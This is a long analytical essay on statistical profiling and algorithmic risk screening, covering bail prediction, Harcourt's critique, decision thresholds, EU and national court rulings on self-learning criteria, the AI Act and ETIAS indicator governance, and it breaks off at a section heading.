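Thomson had already considered the claim that all evidence is ultimately statistical, and thought a defender of individualized evidence could accept it. Statistics may show how far to trust a witness who says the cab looked red, by supporting a causal link between the cab and what he saw. The number of red cabs in town doesn't support such a link.

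Good evidence shows that hunches can be poor generalisations. Feigenberg and Miller's *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?* found that Texas highway troopers searched Black and Hispanic motorists more than twice as often as white motorists, but were no more likely to find contraband in those searches. Feigenberg and Miller estimate that troopers could search all groups at equal rates and find more contraband with the same number of searches.

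The best-known comparison of people with an algorithm is an older study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It examined judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Researchers can see whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. The study therefore relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges being stricter than others. The researchers could take the defendants whom lenient judges released, let the algorithm choose more of them to jail, and compare the crime committed by those still released with the results of stricter judges.

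In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. These estimates describe judges and a model of that period, and were not measured in courts that had adopted the algorithm.

Results elsewhere vary. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts an experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. Their accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The study repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got much the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other data sets. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* contrasts two tools in actual use, a forecasting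 tool that helped Pennsylvania's parole board reduce crime and one at a New York prison that led to wrongful denials of parole.

Bail is a favourable case for the permissive argument. The police have already arrested each defendant for reasons specific to that person, and the judge has to make a prediction in every case. An airline passenger has usually given nobody a reason to predict anything about her, and the alternative to flagging her is to leave her alone. Trafficking is also far rarer among passengers than reoffending is among defendants, so even an algorithm that predicts better than customs officers could be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

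### Why accurate profiling can increase crime

Acting on a pattern can make matters worse even when the pattern predicts well. In *Against Prediction* (2007), Harcourt challenged economists who recommend that police search the group with the higher offending rate more often, until searches of both groups succeed equally often. This maximises successful searches, but the point of having a police department is to reduce crime, as Shalizi put it in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of the book. If the police have a fixed number of searches, searching one group more means searching everyone else less, who may respond by offending more.

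Suppose the police can search 100,000 of a million people, and every search of an offender succeeds. A minority of 100,000 has an offending rate of 6%, and the other 900,000 have a rate of 4%. Each one-point increase in a group's search rate lowers its offending rate by 0.05 percentage points in the minority and 0.1 in the majority, and each one-point decrease raises it by the same amount. These figures are invented.

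| | Equal search rates | Profiling the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minority searched | 10% | 28% |
| Share of majority searched | 10% | 8% |
| Minority offenders | 6,000 | 5,100 |
| Majority offenders | 36,000 | 37,800 |
| All offenders | 42,000 | 42,900 |
| Offenders caught | 4,200 | 4,452 |

There are 900 more offenders than before, but the profile looks like a success because the police catch 252 more offenders with the same number of searches.

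The result holds only if the number of searches is fixed, people have some idea how likely the police are to search them, and they respond to that risk. Most importantly, the people who now escape attention must respond more strongly than the people who receive it. Here each search that the police move to the minority deters 0.05 offenders there and adds 0.1 elsewhere. If the two numbers were equal, profiling would leave total crime unchanged, and if the minority's were higher, profiling would reduce it. The sizes of the two groups cancel out, because searches spread over a large group change each member's risk only slightly.

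Economists usually express responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage change in offending for each 1% change in searching. Because members of the minority offend one and a half times as often as members of the majority, the first moves towards profiling raise total crime only if the minority's elasticity is less than two-thirds of the majority's.

Harcourt concedes that nobody knows how different groups' responses to punishment compare, but still concludes that profiling is in all likelihood counterproductive. He argues that whatever makes a group offend more, such as a lack of legal jobs, probably also makes it less responsive to punishment. This guess is plausible, but most of his argument depends on it. Peter Moskos, who also reviewed the book, found the claim intriguing "more as theory than as practice".

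One test comes from New Jersey, where a scandal over racial profiling led to reforms. *Understanding the Effects of Anti-Profiling Policies* (2010) estimates that yearly arrests of minorities for motor vehicle theft fell by 16–33%, and that such thefts rose in the areas where minorities lived. So policing seemed to deter theft. But the estimates gave no sign that minorities responded differently from the general population, and Harcourt's result requires a difference. This evidence covers one offence in one state, and it doesn't show how drug couriers would respond.

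Offenders can also change their methods. Harcourt (2006) points out in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-takings rose by proportionally more. A courier who learns that cash attracts attention can pay by card instead. The indicator will then catch fewer couriers, but innocent people who pay cash will match it as often as before.

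Harcourt's paper is more cautious than the later essay. It argues that because nobody knew whether profiling young Muslim men would reduce terrorism, nobody had a good reason to impose the discrimination it involved. This argument doesn't depend on any guess about elasticities. It puts the burden of proof on the authority, which seems right when an indicator burdens an identifiable group.

The argument for acting on a statistical pattern is incomplete because it compares algorithms only with hunches. A customs service could also choose some passengers at random. Shalizi notes that Harcourt doesn't want to return to police officers' intuitions, because outsiders can't inspect and criticise intuitions as they can a published formula.

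### Whether a pattern needs a causal explanation

Prediction doesn't always require a causal explanation. A card company can block fraud without knowing why a certain sequence of purchases precedes it, as long as the sequence keeps predicting fraud, which the company can check every week.

Patterns can seldom be checked quickly when screening for rare offences, so an explanation is more useful there. If couriers book late because their employers recruit them at the last minute, the pattern should disappear when the employers start planning ahead, and reviewers can watch for that change. Looking for an explanation may also reveal a flaw in the screening, for example that late bookers were caught more often because officers searched them more often.

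An explanation invented after the discovery adds very little support, because people can explain almost anything. In the earlier example, 50 worthless patterns passed the first test. If 10 real ones also passed, about 17% of the patterns that passed are real. If analysts can think of a convincing explanation for nine in ten of the real patterns and eight in ten of the worthless ones, they will have explanations for 9 real and 40 worthless patterns. The share of real patterns among those with an explanation is about 18%, only slightly higher than before.

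The story is more valuable if it implies something new that could turn out to be false. If last-minute recruitment explains the late bookings, couriers should also tend to have tickets that somebody else paid for, and the analyst can check this in records that weren't used to find the pattern. Suppose 8 of 10 real patterns pass such a test, but only 5 of 50 worthless ones do. About 62% of the patterns that pass are then real. The gain comes from the successful prediction, which the analyst should write down before checking the records.

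Even a well-supported explanation of why couriers book late is about couriers in general. It makes a late booking relevant to whether a particular woman is a courier, but it can't rule out that she booked late to attend a funeral.

### How the answer changes with the consequence

Thomson has a useful way of describing the stakes. The mistake-loss is what someone loses if an authority acts on a belief that is false, and the omission-loss is what someone loses if it fails to act on a belief that is true. The more the first exceeds the second, the surer the authority must be. If only these losses mattered, it should act when the probability *p* that the person poses the risk is high enough that

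*p* > mistake-loss / (mistake-loss + omission-loss).

Suppose that leaving a real case alone always costs 100 units. The mistake-losses in the table are invented too.

| Consequence | Mistake-loss | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second look at a file | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Questions and a bag search | 5 | 5% |
| Refused benefit | 100 | 50% |
| Detention | 1,000 | 91% |

The passenger indicator, at 0.9% precision, would justify only the second look. Other people would choose different numbers, and an authority that counts only its own losses will set the loss from a mistake too low. The authority also has to count repeated checks on the same person together, because four bag searches a year burden someone more than one does, even though each officer sees only one search.

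A welfare office deciding whether to refuse a benefit should usually compare refusing it with asking for a payslip first, rather than with doing nothing. Waiting a week for the answer does the office little harm, while a wrongly stopped payment may leave a family unable to pay its rent. Even a fairly precise pattern is therefore a poor reason not to ask. An authority that suspects a bomb on a plane can't wait a week, which is why it may search at a much lower probability than it would need for an arrest.

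Acting on a pattern may be easier to defend when the action is help, because a mistake then gives someone support she didn't need. Chicago school officials used a risk model to choose pupils for mentoring, and Harcourt calls this the toughest case for a critic of prediction. He still rejects it because he thinks taking resources away from lower-risk pupils would probably do more harm. That is another guess about how groups respond, and the objection is weaker where new funding pays for the mentoring and nobody loses a mentor.

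The formula gives the wrong kind of answer for detention. It would allow an authority to lock up John because 99% is more than 91%, although the court knows only that he was in the stadium. Thomson's murder case is harder still, with two men independently firing at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet killing him. The first man is 95% likely to have fired the fatal pellet and has certainly attempted murder, yet Thomson expects readers to be as uneasy about convicting him of murder as they were about Red Cab.

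## The legal rule that people must fix the criteria in advance

Whatever probability an authority demands before it searches or detains someone, somebody has to choose the features that go into the calculation. For air passengers in the European Union, the law requires people to make that choice, and to make it before the screening starts. The rule comes from a case that the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights association, brought against Belgium's law on passenger data. The Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions about EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), which answered them on 21 June 2022. (Readers who want the official text can search for the identifier given in FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19*, an entry on the website of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency: ECLI:EU:C:2022:491.)

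The Court upheld the passenger data directive, but only by reading many limits into it. Paragraphs 193 to 201 of the judgment contain the limits on indicators.

### Why the criteria may not change themselves

The directive allows a Passenger Information Unit to compare bookings with "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held in paragraph 194 that this word rules out "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can modify the assessment, including its criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

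Changing the weights can change who gets flagged even when the criteria stay the same. Suppose an indicator gives a booking 4 points for a certain route, 3 for cash and 2 for a late purchase, subtracts 2 for a return ticket, and flags anyone who reaches 8. The woman flying to the funeral has a return ticket, so she scores 7 and isn't flagged. Then customs officers catch a few couriers who paid cash, and overnight the system raises the weight of cash from 3 to 5. She now scores 9 and is flagged, though nobody at the unit decided that paying cash should count for so much more than holding a return ticket.

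In paragraph 195, the Court gave two reasons for the ban. First, such technology could make the individual review of matches "redundant". A reviewer who doesn't know why the program flagged a passenger can still read her travel history, but can't tell whether anything in it confirms or dispels the suspicion. Second, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to an effective remedy. A passenger who thinks the system selected her because of her religion can't effectively challenge that if nobody can reconstruct what produced the match.

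Both reasons are about opacity, but a system that changes itself need not be opaque. The points system above could keep a complete log and show the reviewer exactly how it arrived at 9. Opacity can also occur in a system that never changes. The Court therefore banned self-modification but justified the ban mainly by objecting to opacity, and much of the later disagreement about the judgment comes from this mismatch.

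### What the criteria must contain

To be lawful, criteria fixed in advance must also be targeted, proportionate and specific. The Court took this to mean that they should pick out people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime.

The directive says that the criteria may never be based on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, or sexual life or orientation. Nationality, sex and age are not on this list. The Court held that the prohibition also covers indirect discrimination, so even a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if applying it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The earlier example of travel agents who take cash would probably fail this test, because most of the people flagged belonged to one small minority.

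A unit may struggle to notice the problem. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* notes that the directive also forbids units to process bookings in a way that reveals these characteristics, and requires them to delete such information immediately. A unit that wants to know whether its criteria fall mainly on Muslims therefore has no record of which passengers are Muslim. It might make a crude comparison between its flags and population statistics for the places passengers come from. The article criticises the Court for overlooking both the quality of the data and the practical difficulty of identifying discrimination.

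In paragraph 199 the Court suggested a safer kind of criterion, which is how people prepare for and make their journeys. Authorities may consider this conduct where their own findings and experience link it to serious crime. Buying a ticket late and with cash is an example, but living in a certain city isn't.

Criteria must also take exonerating circumstances into account, as the points system does with the return ticket. The earlier rule flagged 20 couriers and about 200,000 innocent travellers at one airport. Suppose the unit exempts people who have flown the route for years without incident, and that this covers half of the innocent travellers and a tenth of the couriers. The rule then flags 18 couriers and about 100,000 innocent people, so precision nearly doubles, from one in 10,000 to about one in 5,600. A flagged person is still very unlikely to be a courier, but about 100,000 fewer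 innocent people are flagged. Exonerating criteria can't help the woman going to the funeral unless her booking shows something exonerating, and bookings don't record that a trip is for a funeral.

Finally, units must review the criteria regularly, update them when circumstances change, and use experience to reduce false positives as far as possible. The Court therefore allows units to change "pre-determined" criteria, so long as a person approves the changes.

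### Whether the Court banned every machine-learned criterion

Paragraph 194 puts "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same, but a machine-learned model can be frozen so that it no longer changes. The words about modifying criteria without human involvement could therefore describe machine learning in general, in which case the Court banned all of it, or they could limit the ban to systems that change themselves with nobody in control.

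Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, favours the broad reading and calls the result a "de facto ban" on machine-learning algorithms. On this account, pre-determined criteria are rules that system designers write, and developing them takes more than finding patterns in clusters of data. Choosing the features before training is not enough, because the model may still learn how to use them without human direction. Kuşkonmaz argues that the ban applies only to the extent that a system fails to guarantee an effective remedy.

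Two days after the judgment, Thönnes (2022) objected in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* to the praise it was getting for prohibiting self-learning algorithms in surveillance. Strictly speaking, Thönnes argued, the Court had prohibited only algorithms that can modify their criteria without any human intervention or review "and/or" are too opaque for an effective remedy. Thönnes presents this narrow reading as a warning that security agencies could get round the prohibition by choosing "the right AI systems", because people take part in some forms of machine learning and future software might give satisfactory reasons for its recommendations. Thönnes had earlier worked on a similar case against the directive for GFF, a German civil-liberties organisation, and thought the Court should have struck the directive down.

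The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed the restriction in an opinion that the Court cited on this point. In a 2022 Verfassungsblog article on that opinion, Thönnes took it to exclude "at least some" machine-learning systems. A year after the judgment, Thönnes and Vavoula wrote on Verfassungsblog that the exact scope of the prohibition was still debatable, but that the Court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention.

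Gerards takes a position between the two. In her Verfassungsblog article, she calls paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" and infers that units may use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions.

The narrow reading fits the directive better. A ban on every criterion that began as a pattern in data would remove most of the units' power to analyse bookings for new criteria. The broad reading would also treat identical rules differently. If one officer wrote down "late purchase, cash, this route" from memory, and another wrote the same words after an algorithm found the combination, only the first rule would be lawful, even though both would flag the same people and a reviewer or a judge could understand them equally well.

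Two passages in the judgment give some support to the other side. In paragraph 199, the Court refers to the authorities' findings and experience and doesn't mention correlations, though it offers these only as examples. In paragraph 184, it rejects a form of "data mining" by refusing to let units use bookings as search terms in all kinds of databases, including those of intelligence agencies. But it objected there because the authorities could build a detailed profile of someone merely because she intended to fly. That is different from looking for regularities in old bookings.

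The phrase "without human intervention or review" also doesn't specify when the review has to happen. An analyst might review a system's changes once a month, after the system has already flagged people by criteria nobody had seen. It would be strange to call those criteria pre-determined, so a person should approve changes before they take effect.

Outsiders can seldom tell which kind of system a unit has. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* found little public information about how the national systems work. In the Netherlands, the published documents don't specify what part the government's Travel Information Portal plays in generating criteria. Agencies may also dispute whether a system counts as AI. Kuşkonmaz recounts that Frontex, the EU border agency, denied that ETIAS was an AI system when researchers asked about it.

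### A model trained once, frozen and signed off

If a unit trains a model on old bookings, freezes it, tests it and has an official approve it, the model's legal position depends on whether anyone can find out why it flags people.

| | Staff can see why it flagged someone | Staff cannot see why |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen and approved | Allowed on the narrow reading, doubtful on the broad one | Outside the literal ban, but both of the Court's reasons apply |
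| Changes itself in use | Banned, even with a complete log | Banned |

If the model is a short list of points, the official knows what she is approving and the reviewer can see which features produced the flag. The Court's reasoning seems to allow such a model, provided it also meets the requirements on discrimination and exonerating facts.

Now suppose the model averages the results of 500 decision trees, each of which puts a booking through a series of yes-or-no questions. The model never changes after the official signs, but she can't say in any useful sense what criteria she has approved, and the reviewer sees only that the passenger scored 0.83. Under Thönnes's "and/or", this model is lawful if the ban requires a system to be both self-changing and opaque, but unlawful if opacity is enough. The Court's reasons support the second reading, because the reviewer and the passenger can understand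 the frozen model's score no better than they could a self-changing model's.

Developers might add software that explains each score. Kuşkonmaz doubts that this would satisfy the Court, because such methods describe a model's mathematics and may not supply what the law requires. The Court was concerned with the authority's responsibility for its decisions, and a passenger would need to know how the system reached its result about her. The doubt seems right, because it is much easier to produce a plausible reason for a score than to show that the reason actually produced it. Kuşkonmaz also argues that an automated system always updates its rules because it continuously receives new data, but this doesn't apply to a frozen model.

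So the rule is probably best read as allowing a unit to use a frozen model if the person who approves it can state its criteria and weights, and the person who reviews a flag can see which of them produced the flag. When the model goes out of date, the unit can train and approve a new version.

### Gerards's objection to relying on experience

Gerards worries less about the scope of the ban than about what might replace machine learning. She reads paragraph 199 to mean that people would in effect take over from the predictive algorithm and assess risk from their own observations and experience. Officials also think in stereotypes, so one risk of discrimination would replace another. She adds that it is far from obvious that human profiling would produce fewer errors or be more transparent.

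The Texas example mentioned earlier supports her point. Troopers searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often, but the extra searches were no more successful. Writing the troopers' experience down as pre-determined criteria would not have improved those searches.

Gerards's criticism shows that human approval does little good if the official shares the prejudice behind the rule. It does not show that the Court was wrong to require approval, because an official can approve a criterion without having invented it. The official can also reject a pattern, whether it came from an algorithm or from a colleague who has believed in it for twenty years.

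She puts more trust in the procedural safeguards that the Court added in later paragraphs. These include consistent practice within each unit, objective standards for checking matches, documentation, and access to the criteria for courts and supervisory authorities. She would have gone further and allowed machine learning only where developers build protection against discrimination into the programming and training, and where someone can detect and counteract discriminatory results. These requirements would work equally well for an officer's rule, and there seems to be little reason to exempt one.

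### Germany: limits on the search for patterns

Eight months later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined an earlier step, the search for patterns. Its decision *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse had bought the Gotham software from the American company Palantir in 2017 and used it to connect separate police databases. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used it in some 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of those cases, they wanted to prevent certain crimes before any specific danger had arisen. The data covered witnesses, people who had reported something to the police, and people involved in traffic accidents.

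The judges declared Hamburg's power of precautionary analysis void. They let Hesse keep using its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Hesse used only an ordinary algorithm, according to the German digital research institute bidt, but its law was loose enough to permit artificial intelligence, and the court set its standards with that in mind.

The Federal Constitutional Court considers a search more intrusive the less it starts from known facts. Searching for a suspect's phone number is at one end of the scale, and asking a computer for anything statistically unusual is at the other. Police may not search large amounts of personal data for undiscovered patterns unless they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law limits the methods they may use. The rule on late cash purchases would therefore face a question that didn't arise in paragraph 194,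 namely whether the police had any right to go looking for it. (The German judgment is about police databases, not airline bookings.)

The court held that a statute allowing data analysis before there is an "identifiable danger" must explicitly exclude self-learning systems. An identifiable danger requires facts that point to a certain type of incident within a foreseeable time and to the involvement of particular people. The court allowed police to use self-learning systems in principle, but only with special procedural safeguards. It didn't specify those safeguards because it didn't need to do so to decide the case.

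The judges also observed that rigidly programmed systems can be too complex for users and affected people to scrutinise, and they required a protective legal framework for intrusive methods of this kind. Their concern about opacity therefore applies to the frozen model with 500 trees, even though that model does not change.

A further requirement, which has no counterpart in paragraphs 193 to 201, is that the legislature must set the basic limits itself and the police must publish the general criteria they add. The court explains that people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and judges get few chances to clarify a vague law. However, GFF, which brought the 2023 complaints, lists two more as pending, against rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

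### France: who makes the rules

The French decision is older and concerns public administration in general. A 2018 law allowed public bodies to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents of the law argued that an administration using a self-learning algorithm can't know which rules it has applied and gives up its power to make rules. They also argued that nobody can publish a rule in advance if the algorithm hasn't produced it yet.

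This is a good objection, and it is separate from the one about opacity. An indicator that a welfare office applies to every claimant works much like a regulation, and in a democracy only those with the authority to issue regulations may do so. A self-learning system would add new indicators without that authority, even if each one came with a perfect explanation.

The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), which reviews French laws against the constitution, upheld this part of the law in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the administration gives up no power when it applies rules and criteria that the body responsible for the algorithm has defined in advance. That body must also keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person concerned, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it handled their case. The Conseil therefore concluded that a decision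 may not rest solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

The last few words settle for France what the EU judgment left unclear. An algorithm may propose a new rule, which the administration may use after validating it. An approved frozen model can qualify if the administration can explain it. The law also requires the decision to state that an algorithm produced it. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, and officials who hear an appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. If secrecy prevents the administration from disclosing how an algorithm works, the algorithm can't be the sole basis for a decision.

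The French rule is much weaker than the European one in one respect, because it covers only decisions based solely on the algorithm. A self-learning system could still send flags to a caseworker who makes the final decision. If the caseworker approves every flag, the decisions are in effect automated. The EU Court closed this gap for passenger data by requiring both fixed criteria and individual review.

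### The AI Act: prediction from profiling alone

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt as examples of characteristics that nobody should be judged on in this way.

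Freezing the model doesn't avoid this prohibition. Under the Act, an AI system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a model that no longer learns can still count as one. But software that only carries out rules defined solely by people falls outside the definition. Article 5(1)(d) therefore doesn't apply to the officer who wrote "late purchase, cash, this route" from memory, though a colleague who got the same rule from an algorithm might have to argue that it doesn't apply. The prohibition also covers only criminal offences, so a bank can still use a model to predict which borrowers will default.

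It is debatable whether the ban covers passenger screening. The exception fits screening badly because it requires facts about a crime, and an indicator flag usually comes before anybody has them. Profiling in EU law includes the automated evaluation of a person's behaviour and movements, which weakens the argument a unit could make that paying cash is conduct rather than a personality trait. Customs services have a better argument when they predict where drugs will turn up. The preamble leaves room for tools that do this from known trafficking routes, which supports using them to choose a flight to search, but less clearly to choose a passenger.

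A unit might also argue that its assessment doesn't rest "solely" on profiling because an officer reviews each flag. This argument depends on whether the officer's check is part of the risk assessment or comes after it. If the check is part of the assessment, it should at least have to add something, since otherwise a signature would be enough to escape the prohibition.

For systems it doesn't prohibit, the Act allows more self-learning than the Court did. Kuşkonmaz saw a possible conflict while the Act was still a proposal, because the proposal classed AI for border control as high-risk, meaning that it was allowed under conditions. The final Act expressly allows high-risk systems to keep learning in use, and requires their developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops. Changes to a system don't require a new conformity assessment if the provider has "pre-determined" how it will change,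 a term the Court also used. But the passenger judgment requires the criteria themselves to be pre-determined, so a system that updates itself within limits set by its maker could comply with the AI Act and still be unlawful for screening airline bookings.

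## Approving, testing and withdrawing an indicator

Requiring an official to approve every indicator does little good if the official signs whatever the analysts send. Approval is a real check only when combined with other steps, each of which can catch a different mistake. Analysts search for patterns outside live screening, write down what a pattern should predict, and test it on new data. Someone checks it for discrimination, and a named official decides whether to approve it. The organisation then trials the indicator, gives it an expiry date and withdraws it if it fails.

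The law on ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation for visa-free visitors to Europe, requires several of these steps. Under Article 33, the screening rules are "an algorithm enabling profiling" that compares every application with a set of risk indicators. Mohay (2025) explains in *Algorithmic immigration control* that the system can approve an application without human involvement. People review only the applications that produce a hit against an indicator, a watch list or another database. Whoever chooses the indicators therefore helps decide which applications people review.

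### From a pattern to a tested claim

Suppose analysts at the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of the EU border agency Frontex, try 5,000 combinations of age, city and occupation. One combination covers 400 past visitors in their twenties who live in a certain city and work in construction. Twelve of them overstayed, or 3%, compared with 1% of all visitors. (These figures are invented, like the others in the worked examples below.)

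The analysts should do this work on stored records, with no connection to the software that handles applications. Otherwise, an idea they are still trying out may affect whether someone can travel. Völkerrechtsblog's *The processing of health related data in the incoming European Travel Information* makes the same separation for indicators of epidemic risk, treating drawing up the indicators and testing the rules as one stage and what happens when a real application produces a hit as another.

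Before testing the pattern, the analysts should write down the risk hypothesis, for example that construction workers in their twenties from this city are at least twice as likely as other visitors to overstay by more than 30 days. This prevents them from changing the claim to suit the results. Without a written hypothesis, an analyst who finds that the construction workers leave on time could still keep the indicator on the grounds that border guards often refuse them entry.

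Writing down a hypothesis also shows when a risk is too poorly defined to test. A pending case about ETIAS in Belgium illustrates this. According to Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, the Ligue des droits humains, which also brought the passenger-data case, is challenging Belgium's broad definition of a security risk, which includes threats to public order, internal security and the international relations of a single member state. The Court of Justice has to decide whether this definition violates purpose limitation, the principle that authorities may process personal data only for specified and explicit purposes. The definition also creates an equally serious statistical problem, because analysts can count overstays, but it is hard to see what they would count to test whether an indicator predicts threats to international relations.

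The next step is a test on fresh data, which catches patterns that arose by luck. If 1% of visitors normally overstay, a group of 400 will have 12 or more overstays by chance about once in 1,100 tries, so four or five of the 5,000 combinations would reach that number by luck alone.

Suppose the analysts look at the next 400 visitors who fit the combination. If the pattern is worthless, about four of them will overstay on average, and if it really triples the risk, about 12 will. The Central Unit has to decide in advance how many overstays are enough to confirm the pattern.

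| Overstays required among 400 new visitors | Chance that a worthless pattern passes | Chance that a real one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 24% |

The choice of threshold depends on what a flag leads to. If it only leads to a second look at the form, the lower threshold may be reasonable. If it often leads to a refusal, the Unit should use the higher one, even though it would lose a quarter of its good indicators. The new visitors should also have travelled later than the old ones, because a random half of the same archive would share any peculiarities of that year.

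Fresh data don't help if they repeat an old bias, and the sources named in Article 33 vary widely in how well they avoid this. Statistics on overstaying come from the Entry/Exit System (EES), which registers visitors when they arrive and leave. They cover everybody, so they avoid the problem with smuggling records, which include only people officers searched. But an exit that the system fails to record looks like an overstay. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, reports that the EES had software problems after it went live in April 2026. If such problems affected one airport more than others, the nationalities that mostly fly home from there would seem to overstay more.

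Refusals of entry are worse evidence because they record what border guards decided, and the guards may have been wrong. ETIAS's own refusals are the worst evidence. Article 33 allows the Commission to define risks from statistics showing that ETIAS has refused an abnormal share of some group for posing a risk. An indicator that flags construction workers could therefore lead to the refusals that are later used to justify it, a feedback loop like the one with the smuggling routes. Reviewers should check whether the evidence for an indicator includes results from an earlier version, and exclude those results if it does.

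*The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska, 2022) cites a Commission decision of November 2021 that further defined the security, migration and epidemic risks. The decision can't have drawn on EES or ETIAS data, because neither system was operating then. It may have drawn on evidence from member states, which the law also allows, but anyone who approves an indicator under it should check its definitions of the risks against the data the EES has recorded since.

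### Nationality and residence as proxies

The discrimination check is meant to catch indicators that predict well but put their burden on a protected group. Article 33 makes this check unusually awkward. Paragraph 4 lists the data that indicators may combine, including nationality and country and city of residence, but paragraph 5 forbids any indicator based on information that reveals, among other things, a person's colour, race, ethnic or social origin, or membership of a national minority.

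The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, an advisory body, addressed the conflict in a note listed in Frontex's document register as *Guidance note 1*, "The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening ...". According to Statewatch, the note gives nationality, country of residence and city of residence as examples of prohibited indicators because they can act as proxies. It uses the example of a Detroit resident, who may face racial bias whether or not anyone knows their race, because about 80% of the city's population is African American.

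Suppose 10,000 people from Detroit apply, 2% of them would overstay, and an indicator flags every applicant from the city. It would wrongly flag 9,800 people. If the applicants resemble the city's population, about 7,840 of those wrongly flagged would be Black, even though the application form has no question about race.

Taken literally, the Board's examples would remove most of what paragraph 4 permits. Only age range, sex, level of education and occupation would remain, and the Central Unit may not base an indicator solely on sex or age. In practice, every indicator would have to depend on education or occupation. The legislators seem unlikely to have listed nationality and residence while meaning to forbid them.

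On a more workable reading, paragraph 4 determines which data the Unit may handle and paragraph 5 limits how it may use them. The Unit would then have to justify each use of nationality or residence. In the Detroit case, it could compare the city's residents with people elsewhere who have the same occupation and education. If the difference in overstaying disappears, the city was only a proxy for something else and the Unit should drop it. If the difference remains, the city helps to predict overstaying, but using it still burdens 9,800 people who would have gone home on time. The Unit would have to explain why that burden is proportionate, which would be difficult for an ordinary overstay.

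Nationality is easier to defend as an indicator than a city. The EU already decides by nationality who needs a visa, and travellers can look up the rules, but no published rule treats Detroit differently from Chicago. However, nationality can follow ethnic lines very closely in some countries, and its use in visa policy doesn't prove that a secret indicator may use it too.

The form also offers little that could replace these features. For air passengers, the Court of Justice suggested criteria based on how people prepare for and make their journeys, but everything in paragraph 4 describes who the applicants are. Similar rules for visa applicants are slightly better because, as Statewatch's *Travel intelligence* sets out, they can also use the purpose of travel and the countries the person plans to visit. Derave and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the ETIAS algorithm could well have an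 adverse impact on certain groups of travellers, and the choice of data makes that hard to avoid.

### Who advises and who decides

Under Article 33, the Central Unit must consult the ETIAS Screening Board whenever it defines, assesses, evaluates, revises or deletes an indicator. According to Statewatch, the Board consists of representatives of Frontex, the EU police agency Europol and every national ETIAS unit, and meets twice a year. Its members know about borders and crime. Because the national units will have to process the hits, they have good reason to object to an indicator that produces useless work, but less reason to object to one that produces convenient refusals.

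The Guidance Board exists to raise that kind of objection. Its five members come from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the two European data protection bodies, Frontex's own fundamental rights office and a forum that advises Frontex. According to Frontex's *ETIAS/EES* page, the Guidance Board makes regular appraisals and issues recommendations to the Screening Board, which may also ask for its opinion on particular indicators. One of its representatives attends the Screening Board's meetings and can see the Screening Board's files. The Guidance Board's recommendations aren't binding. The Screening Board must consider them but can still advise the Central Unit to go ahead.

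The Guidance Board has at least been involved early. FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets* records that in June 2025 the Board discussed the criteria for assessing indicators before use. FRA also reported that in April 2026 the Board discussed evaluations both before and after use. Influencing the test that every indicator must pass is much easier than objecting to indicators one at a time. But early advice doesn't help if the Central Unit ignores it, and applicants will have no way of knowing whether the Unit did.

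One remedy would be to require the Unit to answer each objection in writing before it uses the indicator. Another is to have a named official sign off on it. Article 33 gives the task to the Central Unit as a whole, and a committee can easily consult everyone without anyone making the decision. To be useful, the signature would go on a short file that states how many combinations the analysts tried, how the indicator performed on fresh data, whom it wrongly flags, who objected and what the answer was. If the indicator later turns out to be a mistake, someone can then find out whether the official knew about the problem.

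Statewatch reports that Frontex, in a March 2026 progress report, said there was a growing risk that the data protection impact assessment for ETIAS would not be ready. Frontex also complained of lasting legal uncertainty because the Commission had not issued guidance due in 2024.

### Plans for AI and a launch without a date

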